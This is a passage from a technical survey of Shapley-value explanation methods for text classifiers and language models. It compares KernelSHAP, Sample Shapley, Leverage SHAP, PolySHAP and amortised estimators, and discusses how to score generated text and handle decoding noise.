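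It does not fit the 0.82, which is about 13 times too high. That value also disagrees with the last column. If two independent runs differ by an average of 0.82, each must differ from any independent reference by an average of at least 0.41. But when Yang and colleagues compared KernelSHAP at 200 samples with Sample Shapley on a separate set of reviews, the difference was only 0.058. A handful of reviews with extreme scores may have produced the 0.82, whose standard deviation was 0.29. The row count can explain why the error rises and then falls, but probably not how high it rises.

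With only 25 samples, the software returns the shortest solution that fits, in which most scores are small. Two runs therefore give similar scores, which makes the error near zero, but both are far from the Sample Shapley scores, by 0.043 on Yelp and 0.100 on MNLI.

*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also warns that too few coalitions can make the equations singular. Its method adds a penalty and updates the scores gradually from small batches of coalitions, rejecting any batch that increases the variance too much.

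Yang and colleagues explain the unstable rankings differently. They argue that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on a label, that longer texts contain many more phrases, and that a given phrase becomes less likely to appear in the sample. The last step is doubtful for KernelSHAP's sampling, because the chance that a draw contains both words of a given pair rises with length, from 36% in a 20-word text to 41% in a 200-word text. The chance that a draw contains only one of them falls from 28% to 17%.

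Their point about phrases still matters because interactions between words cause the misfit. But unsampled phrases cannot explain why the error rises between 25 and 200 samples, since the larger sample covers more phrases.

### Small errors and unstable rankings

The squared difference between two Sample Shapley runs is about $2\sigma^2/m$ per word, so it depends only on the noise. The agreement between their rankings also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the scores in a long text are around 0.02 and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean squared difference between runs is then 0.0002, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimals, but two words with exact scores of 0.020 and 0.025 would be ranked in the wrong order in 36% of runs.

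Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found this pattern in tabular data. They ran each explanation five times and compared the differences between runs with a reference level, the difference expected between randomly generated scores or rankings. In the tests they highlight, the distance between two sets of scores almost never exceeded its reference level. But for a neural network trained on credit records with ten features, the top three features changed by more than the reference level in 49% of comparisons, and the top feature changed in 43%.

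Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of the scores were close together, so small shifts changed their order. Rankings could be unstable even for high-confidence predictions. In this study, the seeds mainly changed which 100 data rows filled in missing features. Text methods that use a fixed filler don't have this source of noise, but the difference between the two measures doesn't depend on where the noise comes from.

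### Why output noise did not expose the problem

Tang, Chen and Ji found that adding noise to the classifier's outputs hardly changed the explanations, which seems to contradict these results. But their experiment could not have detected sampling noise, because their curves would have been flat with or without it.

A low condition number also doesn't rule out unstable rankings. The approximation for random matrices gives a condition number of about 3 for 2,000 rows and 512 unknowns, a tenth of the threshold that Tang and colleagues used. Two KernelSHAP runs of that size had a rank correlation of 0.37 on Yelp. With 8,000 rows, the condition number is about 1.7, close to the minimum of 1, but the rank correlation was still only 0.63.

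### Taking out the randomness

Fixing the random seed is the simplest way to get identical scores every time, but it only repeats the same sampling error. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) instead choose the coalitions systematically. Their method, ST-SHAP, groups coalitions into layers and completes each layer before starting the next. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one missing, layer 2 contains those with two present or two missing, and so on.

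With 15 features and 1,200 model calls, the SHAP package's KernelSHAP includes all 240 coalitions in the first two layers and draws the other 960 at random from the remaining five. ST-SHAP also includes all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. If the budget exactly covers complete layers, ST-SHAP draws nothing at random. On tabular data, 20 runs with such budgets always selected the same features.

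Using layer 1 alone takes about $2n$ calls, and Kelodjou and colleagues derive the resulting score:

$$\phi_j = \tilde\phi_j + \frac{1}{n}\Big(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i}\tilde\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi_j$ is the average of the word's effect when added to the empty text and its effect when deleted from the full text. The rest of the formula corrects the total by adding the same amount to every word's score.

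The scores don't change from one seed to the next, but they can be wrong. In the earlier example, a review of 50 words contains 20 words of praise, any one of which is enough for an output of 1. Each word of praise has an effect of 1 by itself and 0 when deleted, so its $\tilde\phi$ is 0.5. The 20 values add up to 10 instead of 1, so the correction subtracts 0.18 from each of the 50 words. Each word of praise then gets 0.32 and each of the 30 neutral words gets −0.18, while the exact values are 0.05 and 0.

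Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 scores with exact Shapley values on five tabular data sets with up to 23 features. The average Kendall's tau ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, depending on the data and the model. A tau of 0.64 means that about 18% of the pairs of features were in a different order, though they describe the rankings as almost the same. Adding layer 2 would include more of the interactions, but it takes another 39,800 calls for a 200-token review.

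Hwang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they replaced random background rows with a fixed summary of the data. The explanations varied much less from run to run. On the credit records, however, their average distance from explanations that used all the training data was roughly three to eight times as large as with random rows.

### Testing whether a ranking is real

Another approach is to accept the noise and test which positions in the ranking it could have changed. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a procedure that starts with the top feature and tests whether its score is reliably higher than all the others. If it is, the procedure tests the next feature against those below it, and so on until a test fails. The user chooses the acceptable risk of an error anywhere in the verified part of the ranking. The tests need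 an estimated variance for each score and assume that the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed.

They tested the method on neural networks for five tabular data sets, explaining 30 inputs from each data set 50 times. The error rate never exceeded the chosen level, but the test often confirmed little. On German credit data, with the error level set at 5%, it failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

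When two scores are too close to call, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate how many draws each feature needs:

$$m = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2),$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Halving the gap between the scores quadruples the number of draws. In "not very good", "good" scores 1.5 and "very" 0.5, with variances of 8.25 and 0.25, so about 33 draws per word should be enough to separate them.

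The StableSHAP algorithm uses this formula to guide its sampling. It draws separate orders for each feature, most of them for high-ranking features that are hard to tell apart. If a test fails, it discards the draws for the two features involved and starts again with a larger sample, because repeatedly testing the same growing sample would produce too many false confirmations.

KernelSHAP computes all the scores from the same coalitions, so it cannot redraw just two scores. For this case Goldwasser and Hooker offer SPRT-SHAP, which uses a test that stays valid however often the program checks it. The test is stricter and often needs more samples. At a 10% error rate, SPRT-SHAP did not verify the order of the top five features across the test inputs on any of the five data sets.

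The scores of minor words in a long text are much harder to tell apart than those of words in a short phrase. Suppose two words in a 50-word review have scores of 0.02 and 0.01, and each word's contributions have a variance of 0.02. By the formula, telling them apart takes about 1,540 draws per word. With shared orders, that requires about 77,000 model calls, or about 22 minutes at the speed of Yang and colleagues' Yelp classifier. Drawing separate orders for just those two words would take about 6,100 calls.

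## Which methods need fewer model calls?

Reliably ranking the minor words of a 50-word review can take tens of thousands of model calls. Newer methods are designed to reach the same accuracy with fewer calls, and each relies on some regularity in the model or the text. Some choose orders or coalitions whose errors cancel, and others fit a closer approximation to the model's outputs. Methods for text can also exploit the tendency of words to interact mostly with their neighbours, or train a second network to predict the scores.

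### Pairing with the opposite

The simplest improvement to Sample Shapley is to follow each random order with its reverse. In "not very good", the order "not, very, good" gives the words contributions of −1, 0 and −1. The reverse order gives them −7, 1 and 4. The averages are −4, 0.5 and 1.5, which are the exact Shapley values, and the other two pairs of orders give the same result. A pair takes $2n$ calls, because the two orders share the calls for the empty text and the full text.

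The result is exact because this phrase has no interactions among three or more words. When two words interact, the whole interaction is credited to the word added later in one order and to the other word in the reverse order. Averaging the two orders splits the interaction equally, as the Shapley value requires.

When more than two words interact, pairing each order with its reverse reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when all of "not half bad" is present. A single order gives the full point to the last word added, while a pair gives half each to the first and last words and nothing to the middle one. The variance of each word's score is 1/18 with a pair, compared with 1/9 for two independent orders.

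Pairing an order with its reverse can also waste model calls. Suppose a review has three words of praise and the model outputs 1 when at least two of them are present. Whichever of the three is added second changes the output, and the same word is second in the reverse order, so the reverse order adds no information.

KernelSHAP can pair each coalition $S$ with its complement, the words not in $S$. The two outputs give one equation, in which the scores of the words in $S$ should add up to the average of the effect measured by adding $S$ to the empty text and the effect measured by deleting $S$ from the full text. For example, the effect of "not" is −1 measured by adding it and −7 measured by deleting it, so its score should be −4. If words interact only in pairs, the Shapley values satisfy all these equations exactly, so the regression recovers them once it has enough different coalition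 pairs.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves more generally that, for every model, KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives the same scores as a larger regression that also has a coefficient for every pair of words, provided the sampled coalitions determine those coefficients. In experiments by Musco and Witter, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

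For unbiased KernelSHAP and similar estimators, *Adalina* gives the exact condition under which pairing lowers the mean squared error:

$$nD\,\mathbb{E}[v(S)\,v(N \setminus S)] + \|\varphi\|^2 > 0.$$

Here $D$ is a positive constant that depends on the sampling, and $\varphi$ is the part of the scores that comes from partial texts. Pairing always helps when the output is a probability, because a probability is never negative. If the output is the difference between two labels' probabilities, pairing may make the estimate worse, because the difference can change sign.

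### Balancing positions and sizes

A word's contribution often depends on how many words are already present. "Not" contributes −1 in first place, −7 in last place, and either −1 or −7 in the middle. The variance of its contribution is 9, of which 6 comes from differences between positions and 3 from differences within the middle position. A program that puts "not" in each position equally often removes the variance between positions.

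When the same orders are used for every word, rotating one order puts each word in each position once, as in "not, very, good", "very, good, not" and "good, not, very". The estimate for "not" is then either −5 or −3, with a standard error of 1, compared with 1.73 for three independent orders.

*Stratification* by coalition size applies the same idea to single outputs. The stratified method of Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues groups outputs by coalition size and by whether the coalition includes the word, averages each group, and combines the averages using known weights. This removes the noise caused by randomly sampling too many coalitions of one size.

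Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined stratification with an integral formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_t\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right] dt,$$

where $S$ contains each of the other words independently with probability $t$. Their method evaluates the integrand at 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of $t$, and at each one spreads the sample more evenly over coalition sizes than $t$ alone would. They tested it on three data sets, one with 121 features, and reported much less computing time than exact methods. The scores there explained a model's overall accuracy instead of single predictions.

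### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. Musco and Witter replaced this rule with one based on *leverage*, which measures how strongly the fitted value for a row depends on that row's own data. If a row has high leverage, other rows cannot easily make up for its absence. For a matrix $A$ with rows $a_S$, the leverage of a row is

$$\ell_S = a_S (A^\top A)^{+} a_S^\top,$$

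where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse.

For KernelSHAP, take $A$ to be the full design matrix after the projection that fixes the total of the scores. Then $A^\top A = P/n$, and its pseudoinverse is $nP$. In the row for a coalition of $s$ words, each entry for a present word is $\sqrt{w(s)}\,(1 - s/n)$ and each entry for an absent word is $-\sqrt{w(s)}\,s/n$. The squares of these entries add up to $w(s)\,s(n-s)/n$. The row already sums to zero, so $P$ leaves it unchanged, and

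$$\ell_S = n \cdot w(s)\,\frac{s(n-s)}{n} = w(s)\,s(n-s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

There are $\binom{n}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so their leverages add up to 1 for every size. Leverage SHAP therefore draws a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then draws that many words at random. In a 50-word text, about 4% of the draws have only one word present or only one missing, compared with 23% for KernelSHAP. The regression weights correct for the different sampling, so the solution still approaches the Shapley values. The method also pairs coalitions with their complements and never draws the same coalition twice.

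Musco and Witter proved that a number of calls proportional to

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

is enough, with probability $1-\delta$, to bring the squared misfit within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this grows as $n \log n$. The error in the scores then satisfies

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

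where $\gamma$ is the ratio of misfit to fit that measures how far the outputs are from additive.

For high accuracy, the second term dominates, and the number of calls is proportional to $\gamma$, which can matter more than the length of the text. $\gamma$ is about 87 for the earlier 50-word review with 20 interchangeable words of praise, and 0.90 for "not very good". By this bound, the review would need about a hundred times as many calls as another 50-word text with a $\gamma$ of 0.90. In Musco and Witter's experiments, errors rose with $\gamma$ for all the regression methods.

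On eight tabular data sets, with boosted decision trees as the models and ten calls per feature, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the average squared error of the SHAP package's optimised KernelSHAP. Since the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of calls, the optimised KernelSHAP would need about twice as many calls to match it. On the largest data set, with 101 features, the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the scores was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP therefore came from pairing coalitions and not repeating them, which the optimised version already does.

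### Guarantees for KernelSHAP itself

Chen and colleagues extended the theory to KernelSHAP's own sampling rule in their unified framework of 2025. To keep the length of the error vector below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, a regression needs a number of calls proportional to

$$\frac{G}{\delta\varepsilon^2} + \eta\log\frac{n}{\delta}.$$

The second term makes the sampled matrix well conditioned. The factor $\eta$ is proportional to $n$ for Leverage SHAP and to $n \log n$ for KernelSHAP. The first term accounts for the noise that remains because the outputs are not additive, and $G$ depends on which coalitions the linear model fits badly.

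In the worst case, KernelSHAP needs about $\log n$ times as many calls as Leverage SHAP. But if the misfit is concentrated in very small and very large coalitions, KernelSHAP can need fewer calls, by a factor of up to about $n/\log n$. Chen and colleagues also propose a compromise that draws coalitions of size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$. Apart from constant factors, its bound is never worse than Leverage SHAP's and can be better by a factor of $\sqrt n$. No single rule was best in all their experiments.

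### Approximating the model's outputs

All these estimators have the same main source of error, according to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. Let $q(S)$ be the probability of drawing coalition $S$, and let $A_{iS}$ be the weight of its output in the Shapley value of word $i$. Let $h$ be a *surrogate*, an approximation to the model's outputs with Shapley values that are easy to compute. With $m$ draws, the expected squared error summed over the words is about

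$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{A_{iS}}{q(S)}\big(v(S) - h(S)\big)\right].$$

Only the part of the output that the surrogate misses adds noise. Unbiased KernelSHAP in effect uses a surrogate of zero, while the original KernelSHAP uses the best additive fit. The original is therefore usually more accurate, despite a small bias. The approximation holds once the number of calls is on the order of $n \log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP or $n \log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP.

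**PolySHAP** uses a richer surrogate, with a coefficient for each chosen group of words as well as for each single word. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

Paired KernelSHAP already gives the same result as PolySHAP with all pairs of words, so PolySHAP can improve on it only by including groups of three or more. The regression needs at least as many model calls as it has coefficients. With all pairs and triples included, that means at least 469 calls for 14 words, 20,875 for 50 words and about 1.3 million for 200 words.

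Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 kinds of explanation, with up to 20,000 model calls each. One used a small BERT-type text classifier on 14-word excerpts from IMDB reviews, for which they could compute the output for all 16,384 subsets of words. Adding interactions generally improved accuracy, but the data sets they name as benefiting most clearly from three-feature interactions are all tabular. With 60 or more features, they could include only a few of these interactions, and accuracy improved less.

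*Regression adjustment*, which Witter and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows any surrogate whose Shapley values are quick to compute. The estimate is the surrogate's exact Shapley value plus a sampled correction for what the surrogate misses:

$$\hat\phi(v) = \phi(h) + \hat\phi(v-h).$$

When a surrogate approximates the model well, little error is left to correct. Witter and colleagues used boosted trees as the surrogate, and their method was the only baseline that matched PolySHAP in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests. It had an advantage in the tabular tests because the models being explained were also made of trees. It did poorly on one of the synthetic data sets.

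*Adalina* uses the simplest surrogate, a constant equal to the average output so far. If a classifier returns about 0.9 for most coalitions, subtracting 0.9 removes much of the noise. The method assumes bounded outputs and needs a number of calls proportional to $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$, with memory proportional to $n$. The experiments used boosted trees for twelve data sets with up to 3,072 features. Adalina did well for several relatives of the Shapley value, but unbiased KernelSHAP could be much more accurate for the Shapley value itself, probably because this version subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size, which can track the outputs better than a constant.

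Two other methods use early outputs to decide what to do next. EASE, the estimator proposed in the first-order analysis, uses some of its calls for a pilot sample. It chooses how often to draw each coalition size based on the results, then draws a new sample and fits a surrogate that minimises the error formula above. The paper reports lower error than existing estimators for the same number of calls.

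*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions one at a time. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts each unseen output and the uncertainty of that prediction, assuming that similar coalitions have similar outputs. At each step, it picks the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. With at most 512 calls, it was the most accurate method overall on 15 non-text tasks with 8 to 101 players.

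The computation needed to choose one coalition grows with $n^4 + t^3$, where $t$ is the number of calls so far. That computation is worthwhile when each call means retraining a model or paying for access to a large one. Saving calls matters less for Yang and colleagues' BERT classifier, which could process 512 altered texts in about nine seconds.

### Using only nearby words

None of these methods uses the order of words in the sentence. Chen and colleagues did so in 2018 with L-Shapley and C-Shapley, where L stands for "local" and C for "connected". L-Shapley computes the exact Shapley value of a word within a window $W$ of up to $k$ words on either side:

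$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{T \subseteq W,\; i \in T} \frac{v(T) - v(T \setminus \{i\})}{\binom{|W|-1}{|T|-1}}.$$

All words outside the window are absent. Because neighbouring windows overlap, scoring a text of $n$ words with $k$ neighbours on each side takes about $2^{2k}n$ calls. For a 50-word text, this is 200 calls when $k = 1$ and 800 when $k = 2$.

C-Shapley considers only unbroken runs of words, which are more likely to make sense to the classifier:

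$$\tilde\phi_i = \sum_{U} \frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\left[v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\})\right],$$

where $U$ ranges over the runs in the window that contain word $i$. The weight is the probability that, in a random order, the rest of the run arrives before word $i$ and the words just outside the run arrive after it. The number of calls is on the order of $k^2n$.

Both methods miss interactions between distant words. With one neighbour on each side, L-Shapley gives "not" −1, "very" 0.5 and "good" 4.5. "Not" and "good" are two places apart, so neither word's window contains the other. Their scores therefore leave out the reversal, and the three scores add up to 4 instead of −2. Redundant words can also get scores that are too high. If the 20 words of praise in the earlier review are never adjacent, each gets a score of 1 instead of 0.05, because its window contains no other praise.

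Chen and colleagues bound the expected error at $4\varepsilon$ for L-Shapley and $6\varepsilon$ for C-Shapley. The value $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how strongly a word depends statistically on distant words given the nearby words, whether or not the label is also known. The bounds apply to outputs measured as log probabilities, and this limit on dependence is hard to check for a real classifier.

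The experiment tested the methods on 1,000 texts from each of three collections, allowing each method four model calls per word. It then replaced the words each method ranked highest with padding and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted label fell.

| Data | Average words | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 326 | Word-based CNN | L-Shapley best; LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind |
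| AG's News | 43 | Character-based CNN | L-Shapley and C-Shapley ahead of the other methods |
| Yahoo! Answers | 108 | LSTM | C-Shapley best by a large margin, then LIME; L-Shapley, SampleShapley and KernelSHAP weak |

Within its budget, L-Shapley could use only one neighbour on each side of a word, while C-Shapley could use runs of up to four words. Chen and colleagues suggest that the LSTM relied on longer phrases, which would explain the gap on Yahoo! Answers.

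Four calls per word is very few for the sampling methods. The results show that using only nearby words is a good choice when calls are limited, but they do not measure how close the scores are to the exact Shapley values. With more calls, the sampling methods would keep improving, while L-Shapley with a fixed window would not.

### A network that predicts the scores

Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT network to score every token in a text, so that explaining a new text needs no calls to the classifier. The training targets were scores from Sample Shapley with 25 orders. This is called *amortised* explanation, because it spreads a large initial computation over many later uses. The network took less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

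The table gives the rank correlation of each method with a 25-order run of Sample Shapley.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sample Shapley, 2 orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Sample Shapley, 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Amortised network | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Amortised network plus 5 orders | 0.71 | 0.57 |
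| Sample Shapley, 5 orders | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Sample Shapley, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The network is therefore about as accurate as three random orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. Three orders took about 22 seconds in Yang and colleagues' set-up, so the network still saves a lot of time. Combining its scores with a few orders for the text being explained helped, but the benefit was small after five orders.

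Computing the network's training scores takes a long time. Yang and colleagues computed them for 25,000 Yelp reviews but found that about 5,000 were enough for good performance. At 184 seconds per review, 5,000 reviews take about 255 hours on one A100 processor. The network therefore saves time over KernelSHAP with 200 samples only after about 270,000 explanations. A different classifier needs a new set of training scores.

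A trained network gives the same scores every time, but those scores depend on the random seed used in training. When Yang and colleagues retrained the network on the same data with a different seed, the two networks' rankings had a correlation of about 0.76. The predicted scores are also not guaranteed to add up to the right total. The network did transfer fairly well to new text. After training on restaurant reviews, it reached a correlation of 0.50 on sentences from film reviews, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 samples.

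### Most accuracy tests use trees

Measuring an estimate's error requires the exact Shapley values, so most recent studies test their estimators on decision trees and tabular data, where exact values are quick to compute even with hundreds of features. For a neural text classifier, exact values are practical to compute only for short texts, such as the 14-word excerpts that Fumagalli and colleagues used.

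| Method | Model calls for $n$ words | Guarantee | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | $n\log^2 n$ for good conditioning, more for accuracy | Error bound with high probability | Tabular and image data with tree models |
| Leverage SHAP | $n\log n + n/\varepsilon$ | Error bound that depends on $\gamma$ | Tabular data with tree models |
| PolySHAP with all triples | At least about $n^3/6$ | Exact once it has all coalitions | Tabular, synthetic, images, one set of short texts |
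| *Adalina* | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | Error bound for bounded outputs | Tabular and image data with tree models |
| ShaplEIG | Up to 512 in the tests | Exact once it has all coalitions | Tabular and images |
| L-Shapley | $2^{2k}n$ | Expected error of at most $4\varepsilon$ if distant words matter little | Text; masking test only |
| C-Shapley | Order of $k^2n$ | Expected error of at most $6\varepsilon$ under a stricter condition | Text and images; masking test only |
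| Amortised BERT | None after training | None | Text; compared with Sample Shapley |

The ranking of methods on trees may not carry over to text. The review with 20 interchangeable words of praise and 30 neutral words is simple enough that we can calculate the expected error directly. With 5,000 model calls, the typical error per word would be roughly as follows.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
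| Sample Shapley | 0.014 |
| Sample Shapley, each order with its reverse | 0.013 |
| KernelSHAP, independent draws | 0.023 |
| KernelSHAP with pairs and all coalitions of sizes 1 and 49 | 0.014 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.016 |

Pairing and complete coverage of the extreme sizes improve KernelSHAP greatly here, but only enough to match basic Sample Shapley. Leverage SHAP does slightly worse than the optimised KernelSHAP, although it does better on tabular data. After pairing, the linear model fits worst when very few words are present or missing, and KernelSHAP samples those coalitions more often than Leverage SHAP does.

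## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

All the estimators so far need one number for each coalition. A classifier supplies a probability, but a chatbot writes text, so computing Shapley values for the parts of a prompt requires choosing a way to turn that text into a number. The number can change even when the coalition stays the same, because the chatbot may write a different answer the next time.

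### From an answer to a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that turns text into a number a *scalarizer*. If the model reveals its probabilities, the program can keep the original answer $y$ fixed, remove parts of the prompt, and compute how likely the model still is to write $y$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_{<t}).$$

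Here $x_S$ is the prompt with only the parts in $S$, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer. For a one-token answer, the expression is the log-probability of a label, as in classification.

Many commercial models return only text. For these models, the program gets a new answer for each coalition and measures how similar it is to the original answer, using shared words or embeddings. It can also have a second language model, the *judge*, grade each new answer.

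These choices can credit different parts of the same prompt. In the example below, the players are the two sentences in "Is Pluto a planet? Answer like a pirate." The answers and numbers are invented. Word overlap is the cosine similarity between the word counts of the new answer and those of the original.

| Parts present | Answer | Judge: correct? | Word overlap | Log-probability of the original answer |
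|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | How can I help you today? | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| question | It is a dwarf planet. | 1 | 0.18 | −20 |
| style | Arr, what be yer question, matey? | 0 | 0.50 | −12 |
| both | Arr, Pluto be no planet, matey. | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Each column gives its own exact Shapley values.

| | Judge | Word overlap | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| question | 1 | 0.34 | 9.5 | 0.025 |
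| style | 0 | 0.66 | 17.5 | 0.025 |

The judge checks only the facts, so the question gets all the credit. Word overlap and log-probability give more credit to the pirate instruction, which accounts for half the words. Probability splits the credit equally, because the exact sentence has a 5% chance under the full prompt and less than a one in 100,000 chance with any part removed. Shapley values are linear in the outputs, but the logarithm is nonlinear, so switching from probability to log-probability can change how the parts of the prompt rank.

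Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar effect on a small open model using Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based attribution method. Nguyen used it to explain three quantities for the same generated tokens, namely their probability, their log-probability and their raw score before normalisation. The correlations between the three resulting rankings of the prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62.

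The model also uses its own earlier words as input when it writes the next one. In Nguyen's experiment, those words received 29% of the credit for a new token, against 25% for the user's question. The formula above holds the earlier words fixed and gives them no score, which suits a user who wants to know about the prompt.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using the log-probability when it is available. Among the alternatives that need only text, BERTScore, which compares answers by their embeddings, came closest to it. But when they showed explanations of news summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more of them judged the BERTScore version more faithful. This result is evidence of what people find convincing and does not settle which number to use.

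We also still have to choose what replaces the missing words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by averaging the fixed answer's probability over every possible replacement for a token, weighted by the model's probability for each replacement. The method changes one token at a time, so its scores are not Shapley values.

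### The same coalition, two answers

A language model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a *temperature* setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. These random draws affect similarity and judge scores but not the log-probability of a fixed answer, because the model doesn't write anything new to compute it.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out in *llmSHAP* which Shapley axioms still hold. Efficiency fails if the program generates a new answer every time the formula uses a coalition. In the pirate example, both parts' scores use the output for the question alone. Suppose the model writes "It is a dwarf planet" the first time, with an overlap of 0.18, and "No, Pluto is a dwarf planet" the second time, with an overlap of 0.50. The question then gets 0.34 and the style 0.50, for a total of 0.84 instead of the required 1.

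The table gives their results for four methods and the number of calls each one makes for a prompt of 10 parts. The window method computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring parts and keeps all the others in the prompt.

| Method | Calls | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, new answer each time | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| All coalitions, stored answers | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
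| Sliding window of three parts | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Deleting one part at a time | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries in the first row guarantee less than they seem to. Naudot and colleagues prove that a part gets a score of zero if adding it never changes any measured output. That condition almost never holds when the model's answers are random, so a part with no influence on the model would still get a small random score, which may be positive in one run and negative in another. These scores are zero only when averaged over many runs.

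Storing one answer per coalition restores efficiency and saves calls, but it doesn't make any single score more accurate, because each coalition enters a given part's score only once. The stored answers are reused only across the scores of different parts. A program could use the saved calls to reduce noise. With the 10,240 calls in the first row, it could draw ten answers for each coalition, store their average, and cut the noise in every score by a factor of about three. Naudot and colleagues write that repeated sampling does not restore efficiency, but that applies only if the program computes a new average each time it uses a coalition.

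Sample Shapley with shared orders needs no store for this purpose, because the intermediate outputs still cancel along each order.

Naudot and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, to name the likely disease from a list of symptoms. Each symptom was a player, and the value of a set of symptoms was the embedding similarity between the model's answer for that set and its original answer. They used the version that generates a new answer each time as the reference. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement with the reference varied least for the version that reuses stored answers, more for a window of three symptoms, and most for deleting one symptom at a time.

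The reference scores also contain random noise, so perfect agreement was never possible. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure when all the scores are positive. For example, the lists (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) rank the parts in opposite orders but still have a similarity of 0.71.

### Noise from decoding and noise from orders

The matrix form of Sample Shapley separates the two sources of randomness. Write the outputs as $\bar v + \eta$, where $\bar v$ is each coalition's average output and $\eta$ is the decoding noise. Then

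$$\hat A(\bar v + \eta) = \underbrace{A\bar v}_{\text{exact scores}} + \underbrace{(\hat A - A)\bar v}_{\text{sampled orders}} + \underbrace{\hat A\eta}_{\text{decoding}}.$$

Both noise terms average zero if the program chooses its orders without looking at the answers. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the Shapley values of the average outputs. If every output has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_d$ and the program draws a new answer at every step, the standard error of a score after $m$ orders is

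$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_i^2 + 2\sigma_d^2}{m}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the part's contributions across orders, as before. More orders reduce both kinds of noise.

With stored answers, adding more orders removes only the error from sampling orders. The scores settle at $A(\bar v + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise in the stored answers. For 10 parts, that noise leaves an error of about $0.22\sigma_d$ per score. An analyst can measure the error from the answers by repeating the same orders with new answers, and the error from the orders by keeping the answers and drawing new orders.

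Similarity scores can also be biased. If the program compares the original answer with itself, the full prompt scores exactly 1, but a second answer to the same prompt might score only 0.8. No part of the prompt caused that gap of 0.2, but the Shapley formula divides it equally among all the parts. With five parts, each gets an extra 0.04, even a part that has no effect on the answer.

A judge can be unreliable even at temperature zero. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) gave a judge two answers that a human reader would consider equivalent. Over ten runs, the answers averaged 0.3 and 1.0, though each answer's score hardly varied between runs. The effect of such an error on the Shapley values depends on the size of the coalition. With six documents, an error of 0.7 in the judge's score for a coalition of three changes each document's Shapley value by at most 0.012. The same error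 for a coalition of five changes the missing document's value by 0.12 and the others by 0.02 in the opposite direction.

A model used as a judge can also fail to return a score. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) used Opus 4.8 to judge whether sources support statements, and 72 of 480 items had no valid score. A program computing exact Shapley values would have to query the judge again or fill in the missing scores.

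### TokenSHAP's averages

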